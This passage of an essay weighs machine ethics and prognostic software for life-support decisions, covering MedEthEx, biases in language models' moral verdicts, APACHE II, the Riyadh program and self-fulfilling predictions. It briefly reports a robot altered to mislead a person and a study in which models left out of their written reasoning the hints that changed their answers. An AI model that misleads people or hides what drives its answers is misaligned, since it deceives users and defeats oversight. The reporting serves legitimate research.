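The argument from complexity concerns unforeseen situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought engineers could usually deal with these by limiting where a machine operates. AlphaGo's designers may not know what move it will make next, but it can't hurt anyone because it only plays Go. The philosopher Erica Neely, another of the eight, answered that some systems will be general enough to encounter all kinds of situations, and that people couldn't step in every time.

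The critics have the stronger argument about prognostic software, because a hospital can restrict the program to calculating a risk and give it no connection to the ventilator. Alejandro Rosas expects moral machines to become unavoidable once AI can learn about any subject, but he also thought that current care robots need only fixed rules linking facts to actions, with the ethics left to their programmers. A language model is harder to restrict because a doctor can ask it anything.

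### Safety and misuse

Machine ethicists also argue that machines need morality so that they don't hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that preventing harm is a matter of safety. Lawnmowers and lifts can hurt people too, so engineers fit them with blade guards and door sensors. People also restrict where dangerous machines are used, for example by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins added that calling a machine "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

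The Andersons replied that ethics covers more than preventing harm. A robot looking after a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. The reply works, but the ventilator raises a more important difficulty with the word "safe". A lift door is safe if it doesn't close on anyone. A ventilator that never stops can't make the mistake of stopping when it shouldn't, but it may keep a woman alive for weeks against her wishes. Engineers can't make it safe in both respects until somebody decides how bad each mistake is.

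But people can make that decision without building it into the machine. A lock can block a withdrawal order until a surrogate has signed, without being programmed with the reason the signature matters. Adam Poulsen, lead author of the replies, suggested combining the two approaches. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient patient steer, to respect his independence, but takes back control before he hits someone. The wheelchair's ethical choices can't override its safety limits. In a hospital, a program might weigh the woman's known wishes to advise her doctors, while a simple lock prevents it from controlling the ventilator.

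Another proposed reason is that moral machines could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. But a machine may not have the details it needs to tell whether it is being misused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagined a woman who has had a few drinks at home and tries to escape from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start.

A hospital might want software to detect surrogates who are serving their own interests. If the program blocks a son's request to withdraw his mother's treatment because he stands to inherit, it may protect her, or it may prolong treatment she would have hated while wrongly implying that her grieving son is greedy. It would do less damage if it alerted the ethics committee without blocking the order.

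### Trust and better judgement

Some machine ethicists think moral machines would win the public's trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked what the public would be trusting. Trust in the algorithm requires that people can inspect it, trust in the designers requires a code of conduct for them, and trust in the development process requires standards and certification. None of these requires a machine with principles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also thought it inconsistent to promise trustworthy machines while arguing that machines need principles because their behavior is unpredictable.

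Explicit principles make a system easier to inspect. Anyone can work out in an hour what MedEthEx's four lines permit, which isn't true of a trained classifier. But most of what could go wrong is in the scores the doctor assigns, and a family who read the four lines would still not know whether the doctor had scored their father's refusal correctly.

The boldest claim is that machines could reason about morality better than people. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that hardly anyone lives as a moral saint, but a robot could. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that calling a machine better requires a standard of moral truth, and every account of how people know moral truths faces serious objections. They added that consistency is a virtue only if the answers are right, that moral judgement may require emotions, and that people who leave moral reasoning to machines may lose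 their own skill at it.

The Andersons doubted that feelings are necessary. They thought emotion often leads people to act badly, and that a machine only needs to recognise the feelings of others and respond to them properly. That may be enough for a machine that reminds people to take their medicine, but it seems less likely to be enough for one that talks with the woman's husband.

The demand for a standard of moral truth is too strict. We don't need a complete theory of moral knowledge to see that a doctor who forces treatment on a competent patient has done wrong, and where ethicists agree, we can judge a program right or wrong by that agreement. But a program that learns from ethicists can then only match their judgement. It would improve on them by not getting tired or favouring anyone, which is useful but falls far short of making it morally exemplary.

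The last reason is that building moral machines teaches us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that people's real moral judgements depend on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation, so programming an ethical theory doesn't explain them. That is true, but the Andersons wanted to clarify how people ought to decide. If ethicists give GenEth two cases with identical scores and opposite answers, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to find a difference they had overlooked or admit that one answer was wrong. Hospital ethics committees could use that kind of check. This is probably the best of the seven reasons, though it supports doing the research much more than installing the results. Winfield valued the research as science but remained sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

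Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called this premature because nobody had started developing such robots for sale. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, considered the arguments on both sides and concluded that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They also suggested asking which kind would suit which setting and purpose, instead of arguing for or against such machines in general. On that approach, the arguments justify a program that advises on life support much more easily than one that acts.

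### Four risks of success

Even a machine that reasons well about ethics could cause trouble. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019), Stephen Cave and colleagues accepted that there are good reasons to pursue machine ethics but described four risks.

The machine may fail, or someone may corrupt it. Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed how easy corruption can be, using a robot that helped a person in a simple guessing game. A small change to its code made the robot compete with the person or mislead them. The ability to work out what would help a person also lets a machine work out what would harm them. MedEthEx would be just as easy to corrupt. Anyone who could edit the program could swap its "accept" and "try again" messages, and it would then recommend the worse action every time.

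A widely used machine may also crowd out other values. If one company's program advised a thousand hospitals, its built-in assumptions about what makes a life worth living would affect patients from communities that nobody consulted. Doctors have prejudices too, but their prejudices differ, and a family can ask for another doctor.

The third risk is that engineers might create a machine whose welfare people would be morally obliged to consider. This seems remote for a program with four lines of logic, and for the ventilator it is by far the least pressing of the four risks.

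Finally, people may exercise less moral judgement of their own. Young doctors learn to talk to families about death partly by making mistakes under supervision. If a program supplied the answer and the reasons for it, they might finish training without having to form their own view. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worried about lost skill. Nobody has measured this loss for decisions about life support, although the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors can lose a visual skill within months.

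### Language models and moral verdicts

Researchers went on building programs like MedEthEx. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes an algorithm from Munich that advises on a wider range of hospital dilemmas. But most people who ask a machine for moral advice today use a language model. It needs no scores, because it can process a description of the case in ordinary words, and it gives a verdict without applying a rule like MedEthEx's. Some companies do write principles for their models. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution. The document influences what the model learns, but nobody can trace a particular answer to one of its sentences as the Andersons could trace one of MedEthEx's answers to a clause in its rule.

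Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But they judged single answers, which don't show whether the model would give the same advice if somebody phrased the question differently.

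*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compares the moral decisions of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with those of people in a series of studies.

- In the first, the models and 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Some set a person's own interest against the common good, and the models were more altruistic than the people. Others set the best overall result against a moral rule, and here the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.
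- The second, with 474 people, varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. The preference for inaction appeared again. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was put, which the people did not.
- The third, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit.
- The last compared models before and after the additional training that turns them into chatbots. The biases probably came from that training.

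A doctor might ask such a model "Should we stop her ventilator?" and get the answer no. A colleague who asked "Should we keep her on the ventilator?" might also get the answer no. The two answers would contradict each other, even though each was confident and came with a page of reasons.

A preference for inaction is also a problem because the model's choice could depend on the hospital's default procedure. The model could favour continuing treatment where a doctor has to order the withdrawal, and ending it where the software withdraws treatment unless someone objects. It might also treat stopping a ventilator as worse than never starting it, although the AMA sees no ethical difference between the two.

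Other studies found similar weaknesses. Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg (2025) showed that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2, more than 10,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model's judgments were moderately to highly consistent, but the models agreed with one another much less. A hospital that switched to another supplier's model might therefore get different moral judgments without intending to.

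The models in these three papers date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released several newer generations. The biases may have shrunk, particularly if they come from chatbot training that companies can change. But when Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto (2025) put driverless-car dilemmas to 52 models, newer versions were not consistently closer to people's preferences than older ones. A hospital would have to repeat the tests on the model it meant to use, and again after each update.

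Reading a model's stated reasons can't replace these tests. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. These weren't moral questions, but a model could also leave out what influenced its answer to a question about a ventilator.

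An engineer might combine the two kinds of program by using a language model to score the duties from the patient's chart and a rule like MedEthEx's to turn the scores into a recommendation. People could then inspect the rule, and the same scores would always produce the same answer. But the language model would have to classify a refusal as fully autonomous or not, and in the antibiotic case a different answer to that question reversed the recommendation. If the wording of the nurse's notes changed the score, the rule would carry the error into the recommendation.

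## Whether software can tell which patients will die

Every version of the ventilator program, with or without ethical principles, relies on the estimate that the woman has a 95% chance of dying in hospital. If the estimate is wrong, even a program with excellent principles may end a life she would have wanted to continue. Researchers have tested such estimates in intensive care since the 1980s.

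### From measurements to a percentage

The best-known prognostic score is APACHE II, a version of APACHE, the program that worried Friedman and Kahn. William Knaus and his colleagues introduced it in *APACHE II* (1985) and reported results for 5,815 admissions to intensive care at 13 hospitals. Each patient's score is the sum of three sets of points.

1. Twelve routine measurements, such as temperature, blood pressure and heart rate, add points if they are abnormal. The scorer takes the worst value in 24 hours, according to Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*. A very abnormal value usually adds 4 points. Consciousness counts for more: the Glasgow Coma Scale runs from 15 (fully alert) down to 3 (deep coma), and the patient gets a point for every step below 15.
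2. Age adds up to 6 points.
3. Severe long-term illness adds up to 5. The conditions in MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis* include cirrhosis of the liver and chronic dialysis.

The total lies between 0 and 71. Medical Algorithms' *Computing the predicted death rate for acutely ill patients with APACHE II* gives the formula that turns it into a risk of dying in hospital:

X = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + a weight for the diagnosis

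risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−X))

Suppose the woman on the ventilator came in with a lung infection, which has a weight of 0, and scored 25 points. X is then 0.133 and her risk is 53%. If she had come in with severe asthma instead, the weight would be −2.108, and the same 25 points would mean a risk of 12%. With a lung infection, she would need 45 points, a very rare score, for her risk to reach 95%.

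A patient's predicted risk of death depends heavily on how staff record her coma. A deep coma adds 12 points, but sedatives can make a patient look just as unconscious as brain damage does. A patient with 33 points including those 12 has a risk of 79%, which falls to 39% if the drugs explain the coma and staff leave the 12 points out. Jacobs, Chang and colleagues (1988) write in *Audit of intensive care* that their hospital in Riyadh gave patients the benefit of the doubt. Staff there scored one woman as fully alert although she had arrived deeply unconscious after a large dose of diazepam, and she died.

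Turner's *Outcome prediction in intensive care with special reference to cardiac surgery* reviews other weaknesses. In one study of 120 patients, doctors and nurses gave different scores to 79 of them, though most differences were small. Another study used a rule that predicted death for every patient with a risk above 40%. The rule misclassified 12% to 16% of patients who stayed in intensive care for one to three days, but 39% of those who stayed for six or seven. APACHE II describes a patient's first day in intensive care, and the woman has been on the ventilator for nine days.

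### Right about the group and wrong about the patient

A model is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% die. Calibration measures accuracy across a group. Thibault (1997), in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, gives an extreme example in which a model correctly predicts that 50 of the next 100 patients will die. If someone used the model to name the 50, it could in theory be wrong about all 100 patients and still have the total right.

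Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well a model separates those who die from those who live. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Turner reports 0.86 for APACHE II and 0.90 for its successor, APACHE III. These are good results, but even a model that scores 0.90 ranks the survivor as the higher risk in one of every ten such pairs.

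Doctors consider withdrawing treatment when the risk of death is extremely high, and few patients are in that range. The table shows how the predictions turned out in the Riyadh audit.

| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 211 | 15 | 7% |
| 11–30% | 172 | 41 | 24% |
| 31–50% | 99 | 51 | 52% |
| 51–70% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 71–90% | 37 | 31 | 84% |
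| Over 90% | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The deaths of all 14 patients don't prove that such patients never survive. Even if one in six could survive, all 14 patients in a group that size would still die about 8% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues took 30 months to collect those 14 patients. Thibault thought nobody would ever assemble enough very high-risk patients for statistical certainty at a realistic cost.

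Laurent Glance and colleagues studied the over-90% group in 1998, using nine years of records from more than 4,000 surgical patients. They compared a policy of withdrawing life support when doctors judged it right with one that also required withdrawal from anyone whose APACHE III risk passed 90% within 48 hours of admission. Relias Media's *Objectives on life-support withdrawal are unreliable* reports that the extra rule would probably save little money, because it affected few patients and mostly agreed with the doctors. Glance's group considered APACHE III only slightly better than a physician's judgement. Because the study examined costs, it is better evidence of whether such a rule is worth having than of how often it would be wrong.

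A stricter rule can still be wrong. Teno, Murphy and colleagues (1994), in *Prognosis-based Futility Guidelines*, simulated a policy of stopping treatment for patients with at most a 1% chance of surviving two months. The policy would have applied to 115 of 4,301 seriously ill patients, one of whom lived for ten months.

### The Riyadh Intensive Care Program

René Chang and his colleagues in Riyadh wanted to predict individual deaths, and they thought a single day's score was not enough. *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis* (Chang, Jacobs and Lee, 1988) described a program that followed each patient's score from day to day.

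1. It calculates the APACHE II score every day and increases it if organs have failed. For example, a patient with 30 points and three failed organs on the first day gets 30 × 1.08 = 32.4.
2. If the first day's score is above 35, it predicts death.
3. If the first score is between 31 and 35, it waits a day and then predicts death unless the score has fallen by more than 2.5 points.
4. On any later day, it predicts death if the score has risen by more than 2.5 points since the day before and is now above 27. It also predicts death if the score creeps up past 35.
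5. Otherwise it makes no prediction.

If the woman's score was 26 yesterday and is 29 today, the program predicts that she will die. If it is 28, the program makes no prediction about whether she will live or die.

Chang and colleagues chose these thresholds by studying 100 patients and then tested them on the next 210, without using the predictions to decide on treatment. Seventy-two of the 210 died. The program had predicted 37 of those deaths, and everyone it predicted would die did. Without the daily trend, the first day's APACHE II score would have identified only seven.

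They put the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4%. This comes from the "rule of three", which also applies to driverless cars with no deaths. After *n* attempts without an error, the true error rate could still be about 3/*n*, and 3/210 is 1.4%. But the program had predicted death for only 37 of the 210 patients. A family told that it has predicted their mother's death needs to know how often its predictions of death are wrong, and that rate could still be about 3/37, or 8%.

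The original paper contained another warning. No patient in Riyadh with a first-day score above 35 had survived, so the program assumed that nobody above 35 would. In Knaus's American data, 16% of patients above that score survived. Chang and colleagues thought their patients might be different, or their scoring more cautious, and advised other hospitals to spend at least a year finding their own thresholds.

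*Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) then compared the program's predictions with those of two doctors and the senior nurses, who assessed every patient daily as either "will die" or "outcome unknown". Between 7.7% and 16.7% of the patients they expected to die survived. None of the patients the program expected to die survived. The program and a doctor or nurse both predicted death for only 20% of the patients who died. The results fit the older evidence that formulas often predict better than experts, but the program's designers ran the comparison themselves.

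### Three survivors among 34 predicted deaths

Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, tested the program on 17 months of data from 1,155 patients at a teaching hospital in Wales, 209 of whom had died. They reported that it predicted 14.8% of the deaths (its sensitivity) and wrongly predicted death for 0.2% of the survivors (a specificity of 99.8%).

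The program had a specificity of 99.8%, but it identified only 14.8% of the 209 deaths, or about 31. With 946 survivors, that specificity implies about two false predictions of death, but the paper and Turner both mention three. Three errors would make the specificity 99.7%, so the published figure is either slightly too high or based on a slightly different count.

With three errors, the program predicted death for 34 patients, three of whom (9%) lived. The rate would be 6% with two errors. Because there were so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

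Specificity looks reassuring because it measures errors against all 946 survivors, most of whom were never close to a prediction of death. The share of death predictions that are wrong also depends on how many patients die. Suppose a hospital with healthier patients uses the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity (three errors per 946 survivors). If only 50 of its 1,000 patients die, the program will correctly predict about seven deaths and wrongly predict about three, so nearly 30% of the patients it predicts will die would have lived.

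Jacobs and colleagues suspected that a change in the hospital's use of antibiotics had caused the false predictions. If so, better treatment had made the old thresholds wrong, and the same could happen to any model based on data from earlier patients. They would not recommend the program for general use without a careful explanation of its dangers. Consultants had judged 115 of the 209 patients who died hopeless, compared with the program's 31, but the comparison is incomplete without the number of survivors the consultants had also judged hopeless.

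### Guy's Hospital and Glasgow

*Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) reported a further test in which the program predicted 109 of 290 deaths without an error. Results elsewhere were worse. *Identification of futility in intensive-care* (Atkinson, 1994) described its use on 3,600 patients at Guy's Hospital in London. The program predicted that 137 of them would die, but six of the 137 were still alive 90 days after leaving hospital. Two of the six died later, and the other four had a good quality of life. *The Riyadh-Intensive-Care-Program mortality prediction algorithm* (Hope and Plenderleith, 1995) found that 24 of the 119 patients the program predicted would die in Glasgow went home.

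| Test | Patients | Predicted to die | Survived | Share of predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, Riyadh | 210 | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, Wales | 1,155 | About 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Chang and Bihari, validation | 831 | 109 | 0 | 0% |
| Atkinson, London | 3,600 | 137 | 6 | 4% |
| Hope and Plenderleith, Glasgow | 617 | 119 | 24 | 20% |

Hope and Plenderleith also gave an overall false-positive rate of 5.2%, which is the same 24 people as a share of all the survivors. Most of the mistakes came from the daily trends, the part that had made the program look so good in Riyadh. They concluded that nobody should use the program to decide how to treat a patient, and that it wasn't worth the extra work of collecting the data.

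The London results caused a public controversy. In August 1994 David Bihari, the director of intensive care at Guy's, said that budget cuts would force him to use the program in clinical decisions. According to The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed*, his hospital trust replied that he had no authority to do so. Bihari, in *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, protested that doctors and families made the decisions and the program only informed them. He acknowledged that one in 20 patients predicted to die would survive, but thought it unethical to ignore the information. Intensive care in Britain was turning away perhaps one patient in four, and dying in intensive care caused great suffering.

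Coakley (1994), another consultant, agreed in *Human side to death computer* that results from similar patients could help a doctor's judgement, but thought any savings should be incidental to the patient's well-being.

Bihari's figure is the same 95% as in the case of the woman on the ventilator, so the results at Guy's suggest what would happen if a hospital acted on it. Half of the patients there died within two days of the prediction, so stopping treatment at once would have spared them at most two days of it, although others lingered much longer. The hospital would also have ended the lives of six people who could have survived. Some families would accept that risk to spare a relative further suffering, but the program's accuracy doesn't make it acceptable.

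### Giving doctors the predictions

SUPPORT, a large American study published in 1995, tested whether better predictions would improve the care of seriously ill patients. Their illnesses included acute respiratory failure, coma and advanced cancers, according to Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU*. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care, and 46% had been on a ventilator within three days of death.

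The researchers first observed 4,301 patients at five teaching hospitals. They then randomly assigned groups of doctors, who were treating another 4,804 patients, to receive extra help or carry on as usual. The doctors who got help received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely result of resuscitation and risk of severe disability. A trained nurse also talked to patients and families about their wishes and passed these on to the doctors.

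None of the five outcomes the researchers hoped to improve got better. Doctors didn't write orders against resuscitation any earlier, and they were no better at knowing whether their patients wanted to be resuscitated. Patients spent just as many days in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before they died. Patients reported just as much pain, and hospitals used just as many resources.

The SUPPORT model distinguished patients who would die from those who would survive about as well as the doctors did, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.78, and combining the two raised it to 0.82. The doctors may have learned too little from the predictions to change what they did, or habits and hospital routines may have mattered more than information. Either way, SUPPORT is evidence against the idea that an accurate score will improve decisions by itself.

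A more pointed intervention had some effect in a trial that Christopher Manz and colleagues reported in 2020. Software estimated the risk of death for patients with cancer, and clinicians received weekly emails about their high-risk patients and text reminders to talk to them about their wishes. The predictions prompted these conversations but did not replace patients' own answers about their values. The share of patient visits with such a conversation rose from 1.3% to 4.6%.

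### When a prediction makes itself true

Thibault's shortage of data is less serious now that researchers can use hundreds of thousands of intensive-care records. But a larger database doesn't help if the predictions or the doctors' expectations have affected who died.

Suppose a model estimates a 95% risk of death for each of 100 patients, but only 70 of them would die if treatment continued. The doctors don't know the estimate is too high, and they stop treatment for 80 of the patients.

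| | Patients | Die | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| If treatment continued for everyone | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| What happens: treatment stops | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| What happens: treatment continues | 20 | 14 | 6 |

In total 94 patients die. The hospital's records show a death rate of 94%, so the model's prediction of 95% looks almost perfect. But if the 80 patients had the same chances as the rest, 24 of them died because of a mistake that doesn't appear in the records. A new model trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake.

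Chang and colleagues considered this objection in 1988. They agreed that a patient will certainly die if doctors stop treatment because of a computer's prediction, but replied that a doctor's own prediction is "just as self-fulfilling". They are right, so old records already contain the effects of doctors' pessimism. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* found that doctors withdrew ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support the circulation more often when a physician had put the patient's chance of surviving intensive care below 10%. The physician's estimate had more influence when the patient had expressed no wish to limit treatment, and when organ failure was less severe. Some of those estimates were surely correct, but no one can tell from the records how many.

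van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this problem occurs. In their example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from exactly the people it would have helped. They die even sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC stays good or improves.

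Their mathematical result covers a simple case with one treatment, one outcome and two kinds of patient. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only those with a good predicted chance of survival. If the treatment helps both kinds of patient, the AUC cannot fall after the change, however good or bad the model was. Patients who lose a helpful treatment are worse off, so a rising AUC in this case is a sign of harm.

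That is close to the situation with ventilators, because the hospital ventilates everyone first and then stops for patients with poor predictions. In the result, a lower chance of survival counts as harm, but a patient who didn't want to be kept alive might disagree.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, in the same setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for decisions. If doctors had used it to change treatment, and the treatment mattered, outcomes would have moved away from the predictions. So a hospital that only checks whether its software remains accurate is checking the wrong thing. It needs to know how many patients would have survived with treatment, and the most direct way to find out is to hide the predictions for a time and continue normal care, as Chang and colleagues did. For some patients this means days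 of treatment that they might have preferred to avoid.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

The best current predictions for individual patients address the narrower question of whether someone in a coma after cardiac arrest will recover. European guidelines from 2021 tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours, then call a poor outcome likely only if they find at least two independent signs of severe brain damage. These signs include pupils that don't react to light, certain patterns of electrical activity in the brain, and no response in the cortex when a nerve in the wrist is stimulated.

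Marion Moseby-Knappe and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier version of this procedure on 585 patients from an international trial. It made no false predictions and identified 39% of the patients who had a poor outcome, which included survival with severe disability as well as death.

Doctors in such studies usually know the test results and may stop treatment because of them. A good result is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from a place where doctors don't withdraw life support. The Italian ProNeCA study followed 346 patients whose doctors continued treatment, and several of the tests still had a specificity of 100%.

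In practice, doctors are less careful than the researchers in the best studies. In 2025 Jonathan Elmer and colleagues asked 38 experts to review the records of 1,431 American patients who had a cardiac arrest and died after doctors withdrew or limited life support. The experts thought that almost two-thirds of these patients had at least a 1% chance of recovery. For 16%, they agreed that the chance had been at least 5%. Nobody can check these estimates, since the patients are dead, and the experts often disagreed with one another. But the estimates suggest that doctors often stop treatment well before the outcome is certain, so software could improve on their decisions.

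Some researchers hope that machine learning can find more in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. An international competition in 2023 used recordings from 1,020 patients at seven hospitals. It ranked programs by how many poor outcomes they found while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the patients who recovered. That limit is useful for comparing programs but too loose for deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Suppose 60 of 100 patients will do badly and a program finds 48 of them. At the 5% limit, it would also flag two of the 40 who would recover, so one in every 25 patients it flagged would have recovered.

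### Machine learning and language models

Newer models for general intensive care use far more data than APACHE II, but they have the same problem as the Riyadh program when used at another hospital. Patrick Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) trained models on 334,812 stays in European and American intensive-care units. The models predicted death with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.87 at the hospitals that supplied their training data. The study also tested predictions of kidney injury and sepsis, and across all three tasks the AUC fell by up to 0.2 at other hospitals. Training on data from several hospitals reduced the drop.

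Tanmoy Sarkar Pias and colleagues (2025) altered patients' measurements to simulate severe deterioration and checked whether models that predict death in hospital raised their estimates enough. The models missed about 66% of the critical cases. Such cases are rare in ordinary test data, so a model can miss them and still have a high AUC. These models underestimated the risk of death, the opposite of Glasgow's error, but a hospital still shouldn't trust a model's estimate of 95% if that estimate barely changes when a patient's blood pressure collapses.

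Researchers also continue to develop simpler scores. In *Developing a Mortality Risk Score in Intensive Care Units of Referral Hospitals*, Wubie, Abdu and Anteneh (2026) used records of 852 patients in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, 35.9% of whom had died. The factors they list include age, blood pressure, consciousness and whether the patient used health insurance. Knowing about insurance may well improve a prediction, because people without it may get less care. But if a hospital stopped treatment because of such a score, it could be letting a patient die partly because she was poor.

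Software can now do much of the clerical work that Hope and Plenderleith complained about. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that calculates a common measure of organ failure, and examines how the score relates to death within 30 days. Automation makes a daily score easy to produce, so more hospitals may be tempted to use one.

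Language models can use clinical notes in addition to measurements. Lavender Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained one on the records of NYU Langone Health in New York, and it predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.95. In 2025 Katherine Brown and colleagues found that two general-purpose models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were much less accurate at clinical prediction than conventional models trained on the hospital's own data. Much more capable language models have appeared since, so the gap may have closed. But however capable a model is, each hospital still has to check its probabilities against what happens there, for example whether about 95% of the patients given a 95% chance of dying do die.

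Self-fulfilling predictions are also a problem for language models that read doctors' notes. A doctor may write that the outlook is poor or that the family is coming to discuss stopping treatment. A model that reads this can predict the patient's death very accurately, but it may be predicting the doctor's decision rather than the course of the illness. If the same doctor then consults the model, its prediction will seem to confirm her opinion independently, although it is partly based on that opinion.

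Trials show more clearly that predictions of death can help when doctors use them to add treatment. In a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that estimated the risk of death from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors in one group received a warning when a patient's risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, against 4.3% in the other. Each patient who survived because of a warning made the prediction look less accurate, and doctors could recognise a false alarm because they went on caring for the patient. If a hospital instead stops treatment because of a prediction, the patient may die as a result, and doctors could then mistake a false alarm for an accurate prediction.

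## Whether software can apply the right values

Even if the software is right that the woman on the ventilator has a 95% chance of dying in hospital, someone still has to judge whether a 5% chance of leaving alive is worth more weeks of intensive care, and her own view matters most. If two patients need the same ventilator, neither patient's wishes can settle who gets it, so the hospital needs a policy. Researchers have developed software for both problems.

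### How often surrogates are right

A surrogate usually has to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into the question of what the patient would choose in her present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that other people ought to follow that choice. Software could help only with the question.

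Researchers test how well surrogates predict a patient's choices by describing an imaginary illness to someone who can still make decisions and asking what treatment they would want. The surrogate then predicts the answer without hearing it. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help. Several studies found that doctors did even worse.

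A coin toss would be right half the time, so the ethicists who call this barely better than chance are too harsh if that is what they mean by chance. But a stranger who knows what most people want can also beat a coin toss, and Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether such a stranger could match the family.

### The 1% rule

Researchers searched surveys of Americans for a rule that would predict whether any given patient would want life-saving treatment. Most respondents regarded a permanent coma, or any permanent loss of the ability to reason, remember and communicate, as no better than death. Many wanted treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of a state they found acceptable. The rule therefore predicts that a patient would want treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it if the chance is lower.

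Shalowitz and colleagues tested the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. It correctly predicted 78.5% of patients' choices, and surrogates correctly predicted 78.4% in the same scenarios. The surrogates probably did better than their usual 68% because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no figures for the chance of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal whenever the description sounded negative. The result shows that a crude guess based on what most people want can be as accurate as a family's prediction, but it is weaker evidence on whether 1% is the right threshold.

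About five in every hundred patients like the woman on the ventilator leave hospital alive. If even one of those five can still reason, remember and communicate, she has a 1% chance of that outcome, which is enough for the rule to predict that she would want to continue. A program that stopped her ventilator at a 95% risk of death would then be acting against her predicted wishes.

The rule and the surrogates were equally accurate, but they probably make mistakes about different patients. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts refusal for everyone in that situation, so it is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive, whereas a daughter who knows that her mother would want this can say so.

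### Similar people and personal records

A better predictor would identify patients whose wishes differ from the majority's. In *Motherboard Knows Best*, Wendler told Scientific American that a 95-year-old with severe diabetes might refuse invasive treatment with a 2% chance of recovery, while a 20-year-old might accept a 1% chance. In 2014 he and Annette Rid formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and choices in imaginary medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a new patient would want.

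Critics objected that this is evidence about other people. Suppose an official filled in an absent woman's ballot because 80% of women her age in her town vote for one party. He might well guess right, but he wouldn't be respecting her choice.

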